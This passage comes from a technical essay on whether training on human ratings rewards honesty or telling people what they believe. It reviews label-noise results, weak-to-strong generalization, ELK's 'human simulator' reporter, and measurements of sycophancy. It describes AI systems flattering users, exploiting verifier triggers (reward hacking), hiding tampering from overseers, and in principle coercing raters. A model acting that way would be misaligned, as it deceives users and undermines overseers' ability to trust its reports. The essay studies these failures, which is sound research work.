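The raters' 300 mistakes favour "say what the rater believes" because they all fit that one rule. If the bad ratings were misclicks, they would mostly cancel out. Suppose the chatbot is learning to predict ratings, and it gives a group of similar true answers the same probability $p$ of approval. If raters approved of a share $q$ of them, the average gradient of the standard loss, with respect to the score that the network converts into $p$, is

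$$p-q$$

so training moves $p$ towards $q$.

With 3 percent misclicks, $q$ is 0.97 for every group of true answers, and the model still predicts approval for all of them. The misclicks only weaken the pull towards approval, which is 0.47 instead of 0.5 when starting from $p=0.5$. An error rate of $\eta$ multiplies this pull by $1-2\eta$. With mistaken beliefs, $q$ is 1 on questions the rater gets right and 0 on those the rater gets wrong. No correct ratings offset the errors in the second group, so more ratings only increase the model's predicted probability that raters will reject the true answer.

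This assumes that the model can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, $q$ is 0.97 throughout and the mistaken beliefs have the same effect as misclicks. So whether an error is random depends partly on what the model can distinguish.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives an exact result for linear regression. A student with $d$ weights learns from $n$ labels supplied by a teacher, whose own weights are off by $\delta$ and whose labels also contain random noise with variance $\tau^2$. The student's expected excess error is

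$$\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta+\frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the inputs vary. Only the second term shrinks with more data. With 100 weights, a noise variance of 1 and a first term of 0.05, the error is about 0.15 at 1,100 labels, 0.06 at 10,000 and 0.051 at 100,000.

### How much random error can a network tolerate?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested the limits of this cancellation in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and varied how many randomly labelled ones they added for each. With 100 random labels per correct one on handwritten digits, only 11 percent of all labels were right, compared with 10 percent by chance. A network trained on them still recognized 91 percent of new digits. With ten random labels per correct one, another network correctly classified 85 percent of photographs in ten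 categories. With five per correct one on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the right category was among the network's top five guesses more than 70 percent of the time.

Averaged over many examples, the loss with $m$ classes is proportional to

$$-\log\hat y_{\text{true}}-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\hat y_k$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The second term comes from the random labels and is lowest when all classes are equally likely. It makes the network less confident but doesn't favour any wrong class. In the digit experiment, an ideal network would give the right digit a probability of 10.9 percent and every other digit 9.9 percent, which is enough to put the right one first.

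A network needs more correctly labeled data as the share of random labels grows. To reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues also added noise without removing any correct labels. They found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining noisy ones, so the results don't mean that a developer can safely let most of the labels in an existing dataset become wrong.

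They also tried structured errors, such as wrong labels that were mostly digits easily confused with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to the uniform case until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. But these errors depended only on the digit, not on the particular image, so no rule could predict which 4s would be labeled 9.

### Errors that depend on the input

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared errors that depend on the image with random ones at the same rate, in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from biomedical papers, labelled tissue images according to whether they showed cancer, and it was wrong on 27.2 percent. The researchers trained networks on 50,000 of these labels together with a small number of expert labels. For comparison, they took 50,000 correct labels and flipped 27.2 percent at random. The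 scores are the chance that a network ranks an image with cancer above one without:

| Expert labels | Expert labels alone | With BiomedCLIP's labels | With randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |

The randomly flipped labels were worth somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels, since 5,000 expert labels alone gave 0.970. Xu and colleagues estimate the worth of a randomly corrupted yes-or-no label from the information it carries, as a fraction

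$$1+\eta\log_2\eta+(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

of a correct one. At this error rate the fraction is 0.156, so 50,000 labels should have been worth about 7,800. The formula was somewhat optimistic here, but right that a large number of poor labels can replace a smaller number of good ones.

Networks trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored close to BiomedCLIP's own score of about 0.84. This held for larger networks too, with six designs of 8 to 89 million weights all scoring between 0.841 and 0.865. Once a network had about 100 expert labels, adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered its score, and adding more lowered it further. For a network with 5,000 expert labels, adding 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874.

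Patterned errors did even more harm relative to random ones on images of skin lesions, at least when there were few expert labels. The result reversed on chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP's labels beat the randomly flipped ones by 0.027 to 0.044. Each X-ray had 15 yes-or-no labels, most for rare findings. If a finding is present in 2 percent of images and 28.3 percent of labels flip at random, only about one "yes" in 20 is right. Random errors would still cancel with enough data, but 5,000 images contain only about 100 real cases. BiomedCLIP's labels only distinguished normal X-rays from abnormal ones, so they were often wrong about a particular finding but still informative about most findings. Patterned errors are therefore worse when there is enough data for the random ones to cancel, and when the pattern leads away from the truth.

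### When a model can cause the errors

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers that it is then trained on, so it can make a rare error common. The clearest evidence comes from problems where a program checks each answer. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, both at random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

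$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

When the error rates are equal, $J$ is again the factor $1-2\eta$. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning when $J$ is positive, but learning stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when it is negative. Programming experiments showed the same change at zero.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. In one case, a model trained with rewards flipped for 40 percent of the questions scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Another model collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that training will work in practice.

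Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers that wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent when the checker approved any answer containing the word "python". When the trigger worked only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse. At 50 percent, the model stopped exploiting the trigger because solving the problem earned more reward.

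The difference between random and patterned errors helps explain why two papers have nearly opposite titles. The controlled experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped rewards at random and, as the paper acknowledges, don't model persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mainly used wrong answers generated by models. *SIMIT* (2026) distinguishes errors unrelated to the input, which leave the best solution unchanged up to a substantial rate, from errors concentrated on a model's existing mistakes, which reinforce those mistakes.

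### Weak-to-strong generalization

Xu and colleagues started most of their networks from ones trained on everyday photographs, which presumably taught them little about cancer. A large language model may already have the right concept before it trains on any faulty labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned that people will eventually have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used small models in place of the people:

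1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels and use it to label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student that gets 75 percent right has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

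| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20 percent even for very weak supervisors, often over 50 for the largest students | rises |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40 percent when the models are close in size | falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10 percent, almost never over 20 | stays low |

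Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained only to agree with the supervisors' labels. They also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Student and supervisor often agreed on more test cases than the supervisor got right, which is only possible if they share errors. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them.

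Copying increased with training time. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. It can't have been memorizing examples it hadn't seen, so it must have been learning something general about the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language benchmarks and about 5 on chatbot preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels, so this isn't a usable method. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly.

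To counter this, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 (false) or 1 (true). CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for labels. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being true and the student's prediction rounds to 1. With $\alpha=0.75$, the student's target becomes $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$, so training pushes the student towards "true". The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training so that the student has time to learn the task.

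With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the truth more often than with its training labels. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the models were close in size. It also adds no information about the correct answers, so it can only help where the student already tends toward them. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which had removed random wrong sums from Doshi and colleagues' network, made no significant difference here.

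### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues then varied the pattern of the errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations for science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also randomly flipped some of an imperfect supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, which means it filtered out the random errors but kept the patterned ones.

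When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, fine-tuned students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, the students often kept improving throughout training.

Later theory connects the student's improvement to its inability to fit the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) credits this idea of misfit to work by Charikar and colleagues in 2024. For squared error, a simple version follows from geometry. If the student can represent the truth, and can also represent any average of two functions it can represent, then the best fit to the supervisor's labels satisfies

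$$E_{\text{student}}\le E_{\text{supervisor}}-M$$

where $E$ is the average squared distance from the truth and $M$ is the average squared distance between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student can't get closer to its labels than 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. A student that can reproduce every mistake has $M=0$ and gains nothing.

The effect of training on weak labels depends on how many there are. In simulations for *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 weak labels fitted them all but was only about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000 labels, it eventually did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse with further training, much like Burns and colleagues' students. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for its own model of the problem,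 that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth. In that model, the student's earlier training and the supervisor's labels are both biased, and combining them doesn't generally remove the bias.

### Does this carry over to human raters?

The patterns in a small model's errors may be unusually hard for a large model to learn, because pretraining doesn't teach it to imitate that particular model. Pretraining on human writing may, however, make it very good at predicting what people believe. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A chatbot that can infer the rater's belief from the conversation is in a similar position. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that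 human labelling errors are also often patterned, because some cases are harder than others and some annotators are less reliable.

The students may also have succeeded because they had already learned the right concept. The pretraining text probably contained questions similar to many of those in the benchmarks, along with their answers. To test this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise classifiers built on networks that had learned from photographs without labels. AlexNet got 56.6 percent right and the better student got 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 41.5 percent of the gap without having seen correct answers in pretraining. But pretraining could still have taught the network to distinguish the objects, leaving only their names to learn, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find the right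 concept from faulty labels alone.

The task closest to the chatbot example, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, had the worst results. Its correct labels were people's actual preferences, including any mistakes they made. A student that recovered the whole gap would therefore have learned to predict human ratings as well as it could, which is what "say what the rater believes" does.

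## Does training on human ratings favour honesty or telling people what they believe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his *List of Lethalities* that learning faithfully from human feedback means learning people's mistakes as well. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) quotes his point and examines it. As a series of steps, the argument runs:

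1. Raters make mistakes that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
2. A model of the rating process therefore predicts ratings better than a model of what people want.
3. Wherever the two disagree during training, following the rating process earns more reward, so training strengthens it.
4. The trained model ends up pursuing good ratings instead of what the ratings were meant to measure.

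The first two steps are about people and data, so they apply to any learner. Yudkowsky adds that perfectly maximizing what human operators reward would kill the operators. But one of the two participants in the dialogue points out that this leaves open whether training on ratings produces a system that maximizes ratings. Most of the dispute is about the last two steps.

That participant defends them by distinguishing between having a concept and being motivated by it. An AI would probably form a roughly human concept of happiness from unlabelled data alone. But training on people's ratings of happy and unhappy situations rewards it for matching those ratings, so he expects matching them to become its goal.

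The other participant objects that early in training, a model hasn't yet learned how the rating process works in detail. A rule like "don't hurt people" is easier to find and might be learned first. For this to keep people safe, the model must generalize from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to "violating people's bodily autonomy is bad", but not as far as "whatever gets a low rating is bad". The argument from rater errors doesn't settle how far a network will generalize.

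Training on more examples of bad behavior may not help. Suppose a simulated scenario lets the AI force simulated raters to press the approval button. The real raters watching would mark this down, so an AI following either "don't coerce people" or "get good ratings" would avoid it. The two rules lead to different behavior only when the AI can coerce the real raters. "Good ratings" is also ambiguous. It could mean what a person would approve of after seeing some snapshots of the world, what the actual raters press, or what the database records. These also agree throughout ordinary training, so several different rules fit the training data, and some are much more dangerous than flattery.

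### An honesty circuit and its competitor

The chatbot example comes from Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* The imaginary chatbot has three parts: an actor that proposes a text, a model that predicts how the user will reply, and a critic that scores the text. If the score is low, the actor tries again. The critic learns from scratch to predict the reward that people give, using the model's internal "thoughts" as input.

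At first, the critic might only check whether the user is likely to reply with a word like "great". Later it could learn an honesty circuit that lowers the score when the text differs from what the model represents as true. This adds little complexity, because the model probably already computes such differences to predict replies. The circuit also predicts reward well, since people give lower ratings to falsehoods they notice.

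An honesty circuit makes the wrong prediction when a rater misses a falsehood or punishes a true answer, and each such case weakens it. A competing circuit that compares the text with the model's estimate of the user's beliefs would get these cases right as well. The model also needs that comparison to predict replies. Skade concludes that the second circuit would outcompete the honesty circuit, or that the honesty circuit might never form, because the two seem about equally complex.

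The answer depends on that last judgement. If the competing circuit takes only 10 more bits to specify, then by the arithmetic used earlier for the chatbot, honesty has an advantage for only about 50 ratings, which would include one or two mistakes. If it takes 500 more bits, the advantage lasts for 2,600 ratings. Skade's set-up makes a small difference likely, because part of the chatbot exists to predict users. He also warns that a real critic would probably learn something much messier than two separate circuits.

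Some other values do worse than honesty in this comparison. "Do what the human wants", for example, presumably means doing what they would want if they knew all the consequences. Working that out takes more computation than predicting whether they will like a text, and the answer predicts the reward less well.

Skade acknowledges that current language models differ from his example. They have no separate critic that starts from scratch, and they learn to reason from human writing before anyone rates their answers. He thinks these differences probably help explain why the models mostly behave well, but doubts the effect will last as companies do more reinforcement learning.

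The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts more weight on this head start in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AIs to end up with alien motives. He argues that natural selection couldn't direct human motivation at genetic fitness because early humans had no concept of it. But language models have to understand "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without caring about it, and still finds it plausible that current models' motives are quite strange.

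His point answers the worry about alien motives better than the worry about rater errors. Human writing is full of people who are wrong about something and people who tell them what they want to hear, so a model that learns to predict it will learn "what this person believes" as well as "what is true". Pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) makes both honesty and telling people what they believe easier to learn, and the choice between them still depends on how much easier one remains than the other.

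### Natural concepts and noisy ratings

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind, including AIs, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If this is true, human concepts are probably simple for a model to represent. John Wentworth defends a version of the hypothesis in *Alignment By Default* (2020), using trees as his example.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but identifying which molecules make up a tree would take a lot more work. In many neural networks, by contrast, a single unit or a simple direction in the activations responds to trees, although nobody told the network to look for them. Wentworth explains this by arguing that most details of a tree, such as the exact positions of its cells, make no difference to anything far away, and that the concept "tree" keeps the information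 that does. A network that can't track every molecule needs such summaries to make predictions.

He thinks "human" is a natural concept in the same way, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will represent human values in some simple form. Much of his doubt is about whether a property of people is a natural concept in the way that people themselves are.

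Developers would then use human feedback to train a system that has access to this representation. The feedback is only a proxy for what people want, but if it is noisy enough, the system may do well by using its existing concept of human values. If the feedback is too informative, the system learns to model the process that produced it. Wentworth says that the feedback has to provide enough information but not too much, and that there may be no amount that works.

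Some invented numbers for the chatbot show how noise could help. Suppose that stating "say what is true" takes 1,000 bits and stating the rival takes 1,500. Raters are mistaken about 3 percent of the questions and approve of half of the answers overall. Some also click the wrong button at random:

| Random misclicks | Ratings before honesty beats guessing | Ratings before the rival beats honesty |
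|---|---|---|
| None | 1,240 | 2,600 |
| 20 percent | 4,100 | 14,500 |
| 40 percent | 39,000 | 147,000 |

Misclicks delay both changes, but they delay the second more and so widen the window, because they obscure the small difference between the two rules more than the large difference between honesty and guessing. But if the rival takes only 10 bits more than honesty, it overtakes honesty before either rule beats guessing, so there is no window at any of these noise levels.

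Wentworth, who takes natural concepts seriously, puts the chance of success by this route at about 10 percent overall, and at only 10 to 20 percent even if a system does represent human values simply. He thinks failure would most likely come from developers trying different training methods and keeping the systems that seem to behave well, which selects for looking good.

A commenter on Skade's essay argues that the hypothesis has another limit, because it concerns structure in the world and so applies to the part of an AI that models the world. The critic, the part that predicts reward, models a single number with much less structure to discover. It may use the world model's concepts as inputs and still combine them into something no person would recognize. Another commenter replies that rewards from a capable judge can carry a lot of information over a whole training run, even though each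 is a single number. Both may be right, since a model trained on informative rewards can learn the judge's blind spots as well as the judge's standards.

### Direct translator and human simulator

One way to avoid rater errors is to collect answers only on questions that people find easy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this may not be enough.

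"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will stay honest in harder ones.

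Two reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while people think in categories such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond among the points and reports the matching category.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

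If a thief tampers with the camera in a way that no viewer could notice, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is still there. A single human mistake in the training data would give the simulator the lower loss. Without mistakes, the two have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one gradient descent finds more easily.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the predictor is likely to have something like the human concept of a diamond in a vault, so the translator can be short. If the predictor divides up the world in unfamiliar ways, the translator may need a separate conversion for each human concept. The simulator doesn't need these conversions, but it does need a working model of human reasoning. That model takes a long description, but the description needn't grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated.

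Developers could try to break the tie between the translator and the simulator with an extra training penalty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, most of which a simulator would ignore. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a viewer couldn't rule out. Its answers would then vary without being more honest, and it could still be simpler and faster than the translator.

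Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method once they find a plausible way for it to fail. They don't claim that simulators are the likely result, and they say honest generalization seems plausible at first sight. Mallen and colleagues' "Alice" and "Bob" experiment is mild evidence for honest generalization, but their probes only had to pick out facts the researchers already understood.

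### Why simplicity can't identify what people want

A model could try to correct the raters' mistakes instead of copying them, but it would need to know which ratings are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify these mistakes, even for an observer who knows everything about how a person behaves.

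They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The resulting behavior, or policy, is

$$\pi=p(R)$$

An observer sees $\pi$ and wants to recover $R$. Three explanations fit any behavior at all. For a rater, they would be:

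| Planner | Reward function | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The rater wants nothing and presses buttons out of habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the rater does, 0 for anything else | The rater wants exactly the ratings they give and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the rater does, 0 for anything else | The rater hates every rating they give and always chooses the worst option |

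All three are also about as short as an explanation can be. Any correct explanation contains enough information to compute $\pi$, because one can apply its planner to its reward function. A short program can then turn $\pi$ into any row of the table. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, then

$$K(\text{row of the table})\le K(p,R)+c$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behavior, where $c$ is the length of the short conversion programs. So the true explanation can't be more than $c$ bits shorter than the absurd ones.

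Reversing the sign of the reward causes a similar problem. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$, so the behavior stays the same. The description of a rater who values truth and makes some errors is about as simple as the description of one who values falsehood and is bad at getting it. More ratings don't help, because the observer already knows the rater's entire policy. Whatever an AI does, some reward function fits the rater's behavior and makes the AI's shortfall in reward at least half as large as the worst possible one.

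As with the chatbot's two rules, the result depends on the choice of programming language, because $c$ is small only in a "reasonable" language, and there is no accepted definition of one. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is longer than those in the table, because they think it has to include many details about human bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

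The theorem applies more directly to "do what the rater wants" than to "say what is true", because a model can learn that Paris is the capital of France without deciding what any rater values. But the theorem weakens the hope that a simplicity bias alone will let a model infer people's values from their choices. As Mindermann and Armstrong point out, people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't derive from behavior. The two researchers call these normative assumptions.

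A language model might acquire these normative assumptions from human writing, in which people often describe their own and others' mistakes. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because writing is also behavior, and taking those descriptions at face value is itself a normative assumption. But doing so might still give the model a usable concept of "mistake" that it couldn't get from ratings and simplicity alone.

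### From ratings to rewards

Companies usually train chatbots on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. First, people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring the answers. Then the chatbot is trained to get high scores while staying close to its starting model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse when this training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

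In the ideal case, training turns the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score and $\beta$ the strength of training. If every answer that agrees with the false belief scores $\Delta$ more than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. With $\beta\Delta=2$, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time would agree 65 percent of the time. One that agreed 0.1 percent of the time would reach only 0.7 percent. A model that already holds firmly to the truth is therefore partly protected, although stronger training would eventually overcome this.

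Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how strongly raters prefer one kind of answer to the other, and not only on how often they prefer it. With the usual method, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, if the reward model can match their choices exactly. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55 percent of raters choose the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, 95 percent choose the correction. The average is

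$$0.9\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx-0.11$$

so the reward slightly favours the truth even though a majority of raters chose agreement nine times out of ten. Raters' errors can thus be common and predictable without making the average reward favour agreement. This complicates the step from predictable mistakes to a model that flatters people.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

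They also let a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On a large minority of prompts, the reward model favoured agreement, and choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic. On the rest, choosing from more answers made the result more truthful. A version of the chatbot trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

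These scores come from reward models, not directly from people. A reward model may favour a false answer because raters liked such answers, or because it fails to detect the error. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited data, which would remove the second cause, but real reward models are trained on limited data.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like answers that sound supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the false belief themselves, which is most likely when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. The researchers conjecture that having someone else rate the answers would reduce sycophancy, but they didn't test this. It would help only with the second cause, and because separate raters have misconceptions of their own, a model trained on their judgements could learn to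 contradict the user and still repeat the raters' errors.

Better-informed raters are the more direct remedy. Skade mentions scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge answers, but doubts it would be enough. A sufficiently capable model may learn to predict exactly what persuades a rater, even one with such help. In the chatbot example, good assistance might cut the 300 mistakes to 30, and honesty would then keep its advantage for longer, but the remaining mistakes would be the hardest to notice.

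Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, and the raters were wrong about that.

### Measuring sycophancy before and after training

If ratings teach models to say what people believe, sycophancy should increase when training on ratings begins, and there is some evidence that it does. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and a tendency in human preference data to favour answers that match the user's views. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively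 flattering. But studies that compared models before and after each stage of training have disagreed about the stage at which sycophancy begins.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to the usual measure, which is how often a model changes its answer. That number depends both on how strongly the user's claim affects the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. They measured these separately with multiple-choice questions. The model's initial lead for its own answer $a$ over another option $b$ is

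$$\text{lead}=\log p(a)-\log p(b)$$

and the push is how much the lead shrinks when someone claims that $b$ is right. If a model gives its own answer 70 percent and the other option 10 percent, the lead is 1.9, and a push of 2 changes the answer. At 95 and 1 percent, the lead is 4.6, and the same push doesn't change it.

The researchers tested 13 model versions from five families, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on four sets of questions. Some were base models, which had only been through pretraining, and others came from several later stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

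When the claim came before the question, as in "I think the answer is B", every base model already moved towards the claimed answer. Base models also responded more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers checked ten comparisons between kinds of claim in five pairs of base and finished models on the four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the comparison went the same way in the base model as in the finished one. Training on ratings therefore can't be the origin of this deference. Some of it may not be deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement.

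Later training made the models hold their answers much more firmly, with median leads about two to twenty times as large. As a result, they often changed fewer answers, although the claims still pushed them about as much or more. A developer who counted only changed answers would have concluded that training had reduced sycophancy.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered:

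| User's message | Base models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", on the fifth of correct answers held most firmly | Near zero gave up the answer | 6 to 52 percent gave it up |
| "I think the answer is X", before the question | Already moved towards the claim | 12 to 52 percent of correct answers changed to X |
| "I think the answer is X", after the model had answered | Mixed | 61 to 100 percent of correct answers changed to X |

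In most of the later models, firmness did little to prevent a change of answer once the user named an alternative. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at each later stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because, they argue, a model treating the user's message as evidence would change its answer less often when it had been more certain. The finished version of Qwen2.5 was an exception, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers. The follow-up results leave out the base version of OLMo-2, which stopped answering with a letter.

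This looks more like the rival rule, and it appears only after pretraining. But it doesn't follow the training stages as neatly as the argument from rater errors would suggest. In the Tülu-3 family, the model gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization then made it give in less. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage. Another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, found that the increase came mainly from preference training. Imitating polite, apologetic answers could teach a model to give in without any ratings, but Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

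Changed answers also don't show whether the models still represented the correct answer internally, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants apparently did. The models were small by current standards and answered with a single letter, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models that reason before they answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, interprets earlier studies as showing that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes. This pattern would follow if telling people what they believe gets easier as models improve.

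In nearly all these tests, the user states the mistaken belief or openly objects, whereas the chatbot in Skade's argument has to infer the belief. A model could learn to give in when users openly disagree but still tell the truth when nobody has stated a view, or it could learn to keep its answer when users object and still repeat misconceptions that most raters share. A direct test of the argument would ask questions that raters often get wrong, without hinting at what the user thinks, and compare the same model's answers before and after training on those raters' judgements.

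## What happens when a model that already has the simple concept is trained on exceptions?

Pretraining has often taught a chatbot to distinguish true statements from popular mistakes, and sound advice from reckless advice, before anyone rates its answers. For such a model, the length of a rule matters less than how far the weights have to move before the model follows it. Keeping a concept the model already uses requires no movement. Getting it to use a concept it has but rarely uses may require little, whereas a new exception has to be added to what the model has already learned.

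Fine-tuning sometimes includes a penalty on this movement:

$$\sum_{\mu}\ell\big(y^{\mu},f_w(x^{\mu})\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

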